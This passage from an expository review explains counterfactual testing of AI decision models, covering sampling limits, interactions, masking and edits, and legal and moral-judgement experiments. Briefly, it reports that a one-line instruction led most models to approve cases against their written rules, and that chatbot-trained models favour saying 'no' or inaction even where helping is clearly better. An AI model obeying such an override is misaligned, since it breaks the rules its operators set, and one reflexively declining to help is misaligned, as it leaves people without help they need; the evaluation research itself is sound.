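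The bound also covers only the population that the tester sampled. If all 300 applicants had salaried jobs, the result sets no limit on the failure rate for the self-employed. Kaur notes that a flaw could be confined to a kind of case that is nearly absent from the test but makes up almost all of real use. To see how much test prompts can differ from real ones, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This difference is partly deliberate, because the test prompts imitate people with bad intentions and most users don't have bad intentions.

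Sampling at random from real cases solves much of this problem, because the bound then applies to the cases that matter, at least as they were when sampled. But random sampling can still miss rare failures. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that a model can have a behaviour so rare among the inputs a tester tries that no feasible number of queries is likely to find it, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

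Testers can sometimes learn more from each query by estimating how likely it is to produce a bad output, instead of just recording whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast still depends on the later queries resembling the earlier ones.

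Another option is to run the test on a model known to have the flaw, which is called a positive control. A bank could train a model to penalise foreign-sounding names and measure how often its test detects the bias. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure catches a flawed model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 10% of the time, so one clean run cuts the odds that the model is flawed by a factor of nine. If the flaw raised the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a row from a fixed list to provide as much evidence. A procedure that flags sound models as often as flawed ones provides no evidence, even if it catches every flawed model.

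### Too many combinations

A matched pair changes one factor. An application with 20 yes-or-no factors allows 20 such changes, but it has 190 pairs of factors and $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. At one query a second, trying every combination would take 12 days with 20 factors and 34 years with 30. The tester can't safely skip even a few combinations without grounds for assuming that the model's rule is simple. If ten combinations were left untested, there would still be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible rules, one for each way of assigning outputs to those ten.

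Single changes can miss a factor completely if its effect depends on another factor. Suppose a model's approval rates depend on the applicant's name and address as follows:

| | City address | Rural address |
|---|---|---|
| **Local-sounding name** | 80% | 60% |
| **Foreign-sounding name** | 60% | 80% |

If half the applicants live in cities, the name has no effect on average, and McNemar's test would probably find nothing because the flips in each direction would balance. The only hint of trouble would be that changing the name produced more flips than repeating the prompt did. To find the interaction, the tester has to compare the effect of the name in the two places. A local-sounding name gains 20 points in the city and loses 20 in the country, so the interaction contrast is

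$$(80 - 60) - (60 - 80) = 40 \text{ points}.$$

A factorial experiment, which varies several factors at once, can measure such contrasts without covering every combination. If a tester sets each of the 20 factors by coin toss in 400 applications, each of the 190 pairs of factors will have about 100 applications in each of its four combinations. That is enough to detect a 40-point contrast, but not a 3-point one. The tester also has to allow for chance, since 190 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce nine or ten false alarms. If a rule applies only when ten particular factors coincide, it affects one application in 1,024, so a sample of 400 would probably miss it.

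Gao and Zhao (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanability of Black-Box Prediction Models*, propose a sensitivity measure that takes account of interactions. When the factors don't influence one another, it reduces to an established technique. The tester redraws one factor at random, leaves the rest of the application alone and records how much the output moves. If $W$ is the original set of factors, $W'$ is the set with one factor redrawn, and $f$ is the probability of approval, that factor's share of the variation is

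$$T = \frac{E\big[(f(W) - f(W'))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f(W))}.$$

In the example above, redrawing the name changes it half the time, and each change moves the approval rate by 20 points. The variance is $0.1^2$, so

$$T = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 1.$$

All of the variation comes from the name and the address acting together, so each scores 1, even though the name's average effect is zero.

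Real factors often do influence one another, as education influences income, and the measure then depends on what the tester assumes about these influences. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024), a longer version of the paper, gives an example in which a factor's share is either 1 or 0 depending on which of two factors influences the other, although the data and the outcome rule are identical. A tester can avoid this by setting every factor independently. But that produces some very odd applications, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the results may not apply to real applicants. A reasonable compromise is to start from real applications and vary only a few factors in each.

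Long texts contain far more than 20 factors if every word counts as one. SPEX, a method for finding interactions in such texts, blanks out different combinations of words and records how the output changes. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" interact, because blanking out "never" turns praise into criticism only if "fails" is still there. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier way of scoring interactions could not handle more than about 20 features, whereas SPEX can handle about 1,000. To reach that scale, SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few words, an assumption that *SPEX* (2025) supports with experiments.

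Undetected interactions mainly threaten the generalisation claim, because new cases will contain combinations that nobody tried. They can also make the pattern claim false if someone takes an average effect of zero to mean that the name never mattered. More testing reduces the problem, but when there are many factors, testing cannot remove the problem without an assumption about how complicated the model's rule is.

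### Masking

Masking occurs when one factor settles the outcome on its own and so hides the effect of another. For example, a model might refuse an applicant if their debt exceeds 45% of their income or if they have a protected trait, such as a disability.

| | Trait absent | Trait present |
|---|---|---|
| **Debt at 30% of income** | Approve | Refuse |
| **Debt at 50% of income** | Refuse | Refuse |

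For an applicant whose debt is 50% of income, adding or removing the trait does not change the outcome. To see the trait's influence, the tester also has to lower the debt to 30%, where the trait alone decides the outcome. If the applicant has both the debt and the trait, neither lowering the debt nor removing the trait is enough on its own to reverse the refusal.

The choice of cases can therefore matter more than their number. If 80% of the applicants in a sample are over the debt limit, changing the trait will alter only 20% of decisions, even though it determines the outcome for everyone under the limit. If an investigator tested only rejected applicants who lack the trait, adding it to their files would never change a decision, because they are all over the debt limit.

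Results from indebted applicants alone could thus support both a true pattern claim and a false generalisation claim. A tester who suspects that debt might be masking an effect can solve this problem with a factorial design, which tests combinations of debt and the trait. Without that suspicion, a tester can start with strong applications, which give the model few other grounds for refusal. A random sample of real cases should also include some strong applications.

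A program that checks the debt first and considers the trait only if the debt is acceptable would produce exactly the table above, and so would a program that checks the trait first. If an applicant has both a large debt and the trait, no black-box test, not even a complete factorial experiment, can establish which of them led to the refusal. The table shows that the model discriminates, but that applicant would need evidence from inside the model to support the reasoning claim about their own case.

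### Edits that change more than one thing

All these examples assume that a tester can change one factor and leave everything else alone, which is often impossible in text. If a tester replaces "Jack" with "Doris" to change an applicant's sex, the applicant also appears about fifty years older. Another pair of names might suggest different social classes. Researchers dispute whether anyone can change race as a single factor.

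Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it combines the factor with a particular way of expressing it. A tester can describe a patient as female by changing the pronouns or by adding the words "patient gender: female". If a model responds differently to the two versions, the effect of gender has no single value.

This affects even the pattern claim, which is about factors, because the tester has observed only the effects of edits. A model that marks down Doris may be responding to her age, her sex or both. She may have grounds for complaint in any case, but the tester cannot say which factor the model failed on.

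Testers can make their edits cleaner. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), some edits are exact because they only replace or remove a sentence of opinion attached to a maths problem. Changing the gender in a passage is harder. The editor must leave everything else unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and can report that an edit isn't feasible. A language model then judges each rewrite, and five automatic checks confirm, among other things, that the gender markers agree and that the length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. These checks catch stray changes to the wording, but a rewrite that used the name "Doris" would still pass them all.

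A language model asked to change one feature of a text may also change others, for example by correcting spelling mistakes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of these side effects by rewriting the text twice. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a confident tone helps a loan application. Tone actually makes no difference, but correct spelling adds 5 points to the approval rate, and the rewriting model always corrects the spelling. If the tester compares a hesitant, misspelled original with its confident rewrite, confidence will seem to add 5 points. If the tester instead has the model make the confident rewrite hesitant again and compares the two rewrites, both have correct spelling and the difference disappears.

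The method requires the side effects to be the same in both directions, on average, and not to interact with the factor under test. A rewriting model's habits may meet these conditions, but the associations of a name do not. Changing "Jack" to "Doris" also makes the person seem fifty years older, and changing it back reverses that effect.

An edit can also change a model's assumptions about things the text never mentions. Gui and Toubia (2023) examined this problem in simulated experiments on people in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a case in which the prompt gave a product's price as $8 instead of $5, and the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different too. A tester can try to prevent this by stating those prices in both versions of the prompt, but that draws attention to details the simulated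 customer might otherwise have ignored, which distorts the decision in another way. Similarly, stating the same age for Jack and Doris could make age matter more than it would in an ordinary application.

The most practical remedy is to change the same factor in several ways that have different side effects. To test the effect of an applicant's sex, a tester could swap many pairs of names matched for age and class, change only the pronouns in other applications, and fill in a box on the form in others. If the effect is about the same every time, the applicant's sex is the most plausible explanation, because it is the only thing the edits have in common. If the effect appears with "Doris" but not with "Chloe", age is a better guess. If every available way of expressing a factor carries the same association, no test of inputs and outputs can separate the factor from that association, and the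 tester can report only their joint effect.

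## Experiments where rules fix the right answer

Sometimes a law, a precedent or a company policy already determines which factors are relevant to a decision, so the tester doesn't have to make that judgment. Legal scholars have used such cases in experiments on human judges, so some of the tests on models can be compared with human results.

### Precedent against sympathy

In 2016, the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding an army that attacked civilians. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

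The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant, with two versions of each (a 2×2 design). Some judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that required it, which supported overturning the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

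In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the four versions 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upholding** | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| **Upholding** | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| **Overturning** | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
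| **Overturning** | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Switching the precedent moved GPT-4o's decisions 22 percentage points in the right direction and the students' about 32. The defendant's character made no significant difference to either. The judges, by contrast, were significantly harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no significant effect on them. But there were only 31 judges in four groups, so a few different votes would change their percentages a lot.

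GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent required it to overturn. Posner and Saran suggest that it may tend to uphold decisions, as appeal courts usually do, or that it may favor conviction for such serious conduct whatever the precedent. Either tendency would also help to explain the near-perfect scores in the top two rows, where following precedent also means upholding the conviction. A tester could distinguish the two tendencies by adding versions in which the trial court had acquitted the defendant. A model that tends to uphold decisions would let the acquittal stand, while one that favors conviction would overturn it.

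In a simpler variation, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling on it as a judge. Precedent then had a stronger effect, which suggests that the role of appeal judge had made the model more inclined to uphold decisions. But sympathy now had an effect too. Oddly, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the remorseful defendant.

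The length of the documents caused another problem. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran think the summaries probably removed the cues about the defendant's character. But by their own description, those cues appear only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. They also ran eight tests on newer models that could read everything, and sympathy had an effect in four, once in the reverse direction. Because these were different models, comparing them with GPT-4o can't show what effect summarising had. That would take a test of one model with both the full and the summarised documents.

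The law also leaves the right answer somewhat open in this case. The precedents were persuasive but not binding, and a judge could argue that remorse is evidence about what the defendant intended.

### Eight versions of a car accident

Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges to decide only which state's law applied in an accident case, and Posner and Saran (2026) put the same question to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*. In the case, Beatrice Parker is badly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such awards at $250,000.

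The answer depends on where the court is. A Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. The accident always happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the parties lived in the other state, so the two courts should give opposite answers. The third factor was which party deserved more sympathy, based on details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer. This 2×2×2 design has eight conditions.

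| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Sympathetic party | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wyoming** | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| **Wyoming** | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| **Wyoming** | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| **Wyoming** | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| **South Dakota** | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
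| **South Dakota** | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| **South Dakota** | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| **South Dakota** | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5 applied the correct law in all 25 runs of every condition. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

The design exposes simple habits well. A model would be right in exactly four of the eight conditions if it always chose Nebraska, always chose the accident state, always chose the home state or always favoured the sympathetic party. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the law in every South Dakota run and in no Wyoming run, perhaps because it treated the home state's law as the right one everywhere. It would have had a perfect score if Posner and Saran had tested only the South Dakota court.

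Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and Llama 4 Scout in 50%. None of these models showed an effect of sympathy.

GPT-5's score rules out all four habits, but it doesn't prove that the model worked out the answer from the documents. Wyoming and South Dakota are real states, so GPT-5 may have learned in training which doctrine each one uses. Posner and Saran checked for a narrower kind of memory by asking the model which study the materials came from. It failed to identify the study and several times wrongly credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A tester could check whether the model relies on the documents or on memory by swapping the two states' doctrines in the documents or inventing a new state.

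The model might also be using the shortcut of siding with whichever party cites local courts. In the South Dakota files, one side relies on two decisions of the state's supreme court, while the other cites a case from Hawaii. Adding irrelevant local cases to the weaker side's brief would show whether the model uses this shortcut. The 200 runs also repeat only eight versions of one case, so they show that GPT-5 is consistent here but provide little evidence of how often it would follow the law in 200 different cases.

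Wyoming's doctrine is a rule, which leaves little discretion, while South Dakota's is a standard, which calls for judgement. The judges followed the law in 10 of 13 Wyoming cases and 22 of 48 South Dakota cases. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the common view that rules constrain judges more than standards do. However, Klerman and Spamann acknowledged a confound, which is that the doctrines also differ in substance. Wyoming's selects the law of the accident state, and South Dakota's selects the law of the home state. Judges who felt that the accident state's law should apply would produce the same gap.

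Testing two more courts would resolve this, one with a strict rule that selects the home state and one with a flexible standard that points to the accident state. The confound also affects the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which did better in Wyoming too. GPT-5 made no errors in either court.

### What a missing effect can show

A small or noisy experiment can easily miss an effect of sympathy. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, designed a study to address this problem. They gave eight models nine cases governed by written rules on loans, medical triage and university grade appeals. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, but the rules require 680. The file also contains either an emotional story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. Since neither changes the score, the model should refuse the loan in both versions.

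Across 16,564 responses, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins treated this as evidence that the stories had almost no effect. They counted any effect within 3 percentage points of zero as negligible, and the whole interval fell inside that range. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 18.7 times as likely if the stories had no effect as if they had an effect of roughly the size seen in people. Under other assumptions about the likely size of the effect, this ratio was between 6 and 63.

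The third argument came from a positive control. When the researchers changed a fact that mattered, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly 82% of the time, so they weren't just repeating one answer. But in two of the grade appeals, the rates were only 44% and 55%. If a model often misses a decisive change in the evidence, its failure to react to a sad story is not very reassuring.

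Chun and Elkins also tested a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules. The approval rate rose from 34% to 85%, although Claude Haiku 4.5's rate hardly changed. This shows that most of the models could be made to break the rules, but the emotional stories still made almost no difference.

The models might have ignored the stories only because the prompt labeled them inadmissible. When Chun and Elkins removed the label and the instruction to ignore the story, the effect was +1.0 points. When they also deleted the rules against such stories and put the story among the facts of the case, the effect was +2.4 points. The second effect was not statistically significant, but its interval ran from −1.1 to +5.8, well past the 3-point margin, so the hardest version of the test does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

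Three models made every decision correctly even when the thresholds were unusual, such as a credit score of 723. This is good evidence that they read the number in the written rule and did not rely only on what lenders and hospitals usually do. A rule that reversed the usual direction, approving only scores below 680, would be a harder test, because a model that associates high scores with approval would get it wrong.

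Clear thresholds may also hide the influence of a story, so Chun and Elkins tried three cases that required judgement. The average effect was +2.3 points, and it was +8.2 in a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". Neither effect was statistically significant, but both intervals included effects large enough to matter to a university.

Five immigration cases did produce a small, detectable shift of +0.8 points, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1. That is about one extra favourable decision per 125 applications, within the margin that Chun and Elkins had set. The shift varied by model and by case. It was +6.1 points for the small model Llama-3-8B, but an asylum case with accounts of torture showed no shift in any model. Chun and Elkins note that immigration law contains exceptions, so a story of hardship can suggest a legal ground for approval. A model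 that responded to the story might be reacting to relevant evidence. Stating in both versions that no exception applies would help to show whether a model was responding to the hardship itself or to a possible legal ground.

### Past decisions and skilled advocates

Some organisations give a model not only the rules and the facts but also similar past cases retrieved from a database, which exposes the model to any mistakes in the database. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the influence of a past case's facts from that of its recorded outcome. They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb and Apple, and selected 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes.

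With each request, the researchers showed the model three past cases that were nearly identical to it. The facts called for approval in the strong cases, as when a guest had no hot water at all, and for denial in the weak ones, as when the shower sprayed a little to one side. They then changed the recorded decisions without changing the facts. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate for the new request.

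| Recorded decisions | Strong past cases | Weak past cases |
|---|---|---|
| **All approved** | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| **None shown** | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| **All denied** | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 39 points on average. The written criteria did not mention past decisions, which were therefore irrelevant under the policy. Warning the model that the records might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. However, the policies did not settle many of these requests, and a person might reasonably treat past decisions as a guide to how the company interprets its rules.

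DeepSeek may instead have been copying the word "APPROVE" from earlier in its prompt. To test this, Yao and colleagues showed it past cases that resembled a different request under the same policy. If the model were only copying the word, the effect should have changed little, but it fell from 40 points to 6 and was no longer statistically detectable. The model was apparently sensitive to how closely the cases resembled the request it was deciding.

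The facts had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, strong past cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24 points compared with weak ones. All six Claude and GPT models in the study shifted the same way, by 13 to 41 points. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations but could not separate them. The model may be using the strong cases to work out what the new request lacks, or the request may just look worse by comparison. Strong cases about something quite different would help separate the two, because they would reveal little about what the request lacks but could still make it look worse. The test with another request's cases comes close to this, and the effect was still 17 points, which suggests that comparison is at least part of the explanation.

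Recorded decisions had less effect on the larger models. The researchers detected no overall tendency to follow them in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol tended to go against them in one set of tests. Opus did react to them in individual cases, though. In one set of tests, past approvals made it more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

Advocates' arguments should influence a court, but not so much that the better writer always wins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied how persuadable the models are, using 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed. The law does not fix the right answer in these cases, but it does imply that the outcome should not depend heavily on which advocate a party has.

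Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each appeal, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each judge read arguments by two different advocates. If the advocates won $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, the judge's persuadability was

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

An advocate who wins 75 contests out of 100 therefore gives a score of 0.25. Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments should score close to zero. Every judge scored above zero. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time.

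Stronger advocates may have won because they found better legal points, which is how persuasion ought to work, or because they wrote more impressively. To help separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If weaker advocates had lost mainly because they missed legal points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. With most judges, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that presentation mattered. This isn't conclusive, since a strong advocate might also make better use of the summary. A cleaner test would have one model rewrite both sides' arguments in the same style without changing their content.

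A low score is also ambiguous. It could come from a judge that makes consistent, well-founded decisions, or from one that can't tell good arguments from bad ones and always picks whichever comes first. Suttle and Lillis randomised the order of the arguments, so the second judge would favour each advocate about equally often and look independent. If the same two arguments were presented in the opposite order, the first judge would keep its decision and the second would reverse it. Suttle and Lillis varied the order for this reason, and also gave judges only one side's argument. They report evidence that some of the low-scoring models failed to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

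### Whether following the rule is the right standard

Legal realists hold that morality and policy influence judges as well as formal law, and many think this is often good. On that view, a perfect score for following the law may be a defect. Posner and Saran take this objection seriously. They argue that because GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as students did, anyone who considers it a better judge than the professionals must think the students are better judges too. This doesn't follow, because experience can make judges better overall without improving them in every respect, and their greater sympathy for remorseful defendants may not be an improvement.

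The accident case is better evidence for the realists. The judges departed from the law in 19 of the 28 cases where it required the cap on damages, but in only 10 of the 33 where it didn't. Posner and Saran suggest that many of them thought it unjust to deprive a badly injured woman of most of her award, though they caution that the sample is too small to be sure. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment. Some models showed a similar aversion to the cap. GPT-4o mentioned it in 7 of the 21 decisions where it wrongly chose Nebraska law.

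The judges' written opinions support this reading only in part. Both Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap appealed to a public policy exception, as a realist would expect. But 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer clearly erred by looking at where the parties lived at the time of the trial instead of the accident. Others may not have been wrong. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always selects the home state, and one judge gave a reasoned case for Kansas law based on where Parker was treated and where the friends had rented the car.

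If the realists are right, testers can still use counterfactual tests, but they need a different list of relevant factors. A judge who departs from the law for the sake of justice should do so more often as the injustice grows. A tester could keep the law fixed and vary the award from $260,000, where the cap would cost Parker very little, to $5 million, where it would cost her almost all of the award. A careless judge would make about as many errors at either amount, and a strict formalist would apply the cap every time. The experiment could show which pattern a model follows, but not how large an injustice has to be before a judge should set the rule aside.

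## Experiments on moral judgement, where the right answer is disputed

Moral questions rarely come with a statute or company policy that fixes which factors are relevant. In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in *Nature* for testing models on such questions. The plan distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. As the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) explains, performance means giving morally appropriate outputs, and competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Calling a model competent is therefore a claim about its reasoning. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the plan, doubts that current models are competent but thinks future ones might be.

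Good performance on standard moral dilemmas is weak evidence of competence, because a model's training text contains those dilemmas and much commentary on them, which the model can imitate. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to write cases that are unlikely to appear in training text. In one of their cases, a man donates sperm to help his son have a child. According to the news report *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the case looks like incest but has different ethical implications. A model that had only learned to condemn whatever resembles incest would wrongly condemn this case.

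Moore and Gottlieb's course slides, *Moral evaluations*, turn this case into a pair. In one version, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to keep it secret from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. A model should judge the two differently, but one that did so might be reacting to the sex, the secrecy or merely the word "licensed". A third version, with a clinic donation that the wife hides from her husband, would help separate these explanations.

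Haas and colleagues also want testers to ask the same question in several formats. They cite a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

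The last part of the plan is to write cases with replaceable details, only some of which matter morally. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers need to vary both kinds of detail, because a model that never changes its verdict will pass a test that changes only the day, and a model that changes its verdict after every edit will pass a test that only adds the party.

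### Details that may or may not matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They kept the options the same but rewrote the descriptions in up to three ways. One version spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and another replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options.

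Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted in the same direction, by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the text spelled out the benefit. On average, the models instead reacted most to the explicit benefit and least to the relationship.

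Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict agreement about what should change the answer. The small model OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people's answers on only 35% of the originals, but its reactions to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on 50%, but its reactions to close relationships correlated with theirs at only 0.09. These correlations are rough because each is based on at most 20 dilemmas, but they show why testing only one version of each dilemma can mislead.

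Whether these shifts are faults is a moral question. A strict utilitarian thinks a stranger's life counts as much as a brother's, and so would say that a model that breaks the rule only for family fails an invariance test. Someone who thinks we owe more to our own families would say it passes a directional test, and would worry about a model that didn't shift. The survey can't settle this, because it records how people react and not whether they are right to. Shifts caused by vivid descriptions of suffering are hard to judge for a different reason: "terrified screams" may sway a reader unfairly or may be evidence of how bad the situation is.

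Other researchers have avoided the problem by choosing details that hardly anyone would defend as relevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short texts about unrelated experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties. On questions with a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing that answer by an average of 30 percentage points.

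Much of that drop probably came from adding any text at all, because unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones. Tone had a far larger effect when a model judged other people's behaviour. With unpleasant texts, Gemma-3-4B was 48 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" than with no text, and 53 points more likely than with neutral texts. Three of the four models in the main experiments had only 3 or 4 billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models now in use.

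### Favouring inaction, and favouring "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first of its four studies used 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports the results for the nine problems. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before.

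Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they might not call a preference for inaction a bias. They could defend some of the models' caution in the dilemmas on this basis. The altruism results are harder to defend this way, because the choice there is whether to help, not whether to cause harm.

The models' advice also depended on how the question was worded, which no moral theory supports. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this rewording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by averages ranging from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

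Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the version without chatbot training and a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments had neither.

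A reworded question can show that something other than the moral issue affects the answer, but not what that something is. The model may like the word "no", or it may like whichever option comes last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, endorsed the same course of action 91 points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes". That was with "yes" printed before "no". Huang's figures imply that the gap shrank to 49 points when "no" came first. The word and the position therefore contributed

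$$\frac{91+49}{2} = 70 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{91-49}{2} = 21 \text{ points}.$$

Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, to test whether a model tends to affirm whatever proposition it is given. GPT-5.6-Luna had shown almost no bias in the yes–no test. With neutral labels, it leaned towards affirming by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, both when asked if it approved of an action and when asked if it opposed the same action. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this tendency in the yes–no test.

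Strong opinions can mask a bias too. Huang fitted the probability of endorsing an action under two wordings with the formula

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

where $\theta$ is how strongly the model favours the action on rating scales, from −1 to 1, $m$ is how far the wording pushes it, and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as $\theta$ rises. Take a model with $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. If it slightly favours an action ($\theta = 0.1$), it will endorse the action 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If it strongly favours the action ($\theta = 0.9$), both figures are above 99.9%. A tester who used only easy cases would conclude that wording has no effect on this model.

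The simplest remedy is to drop the fixed options. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify each one. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the classifications, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings. This method makes a model's verdict much clearer, but it doesn't show whether the verdict is good.

### Explanations that sound mature

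Some researchers have judged models by the reasons they give in free text. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including whether a man called Heinz may steal a drug to save his dying wife. A language model then assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

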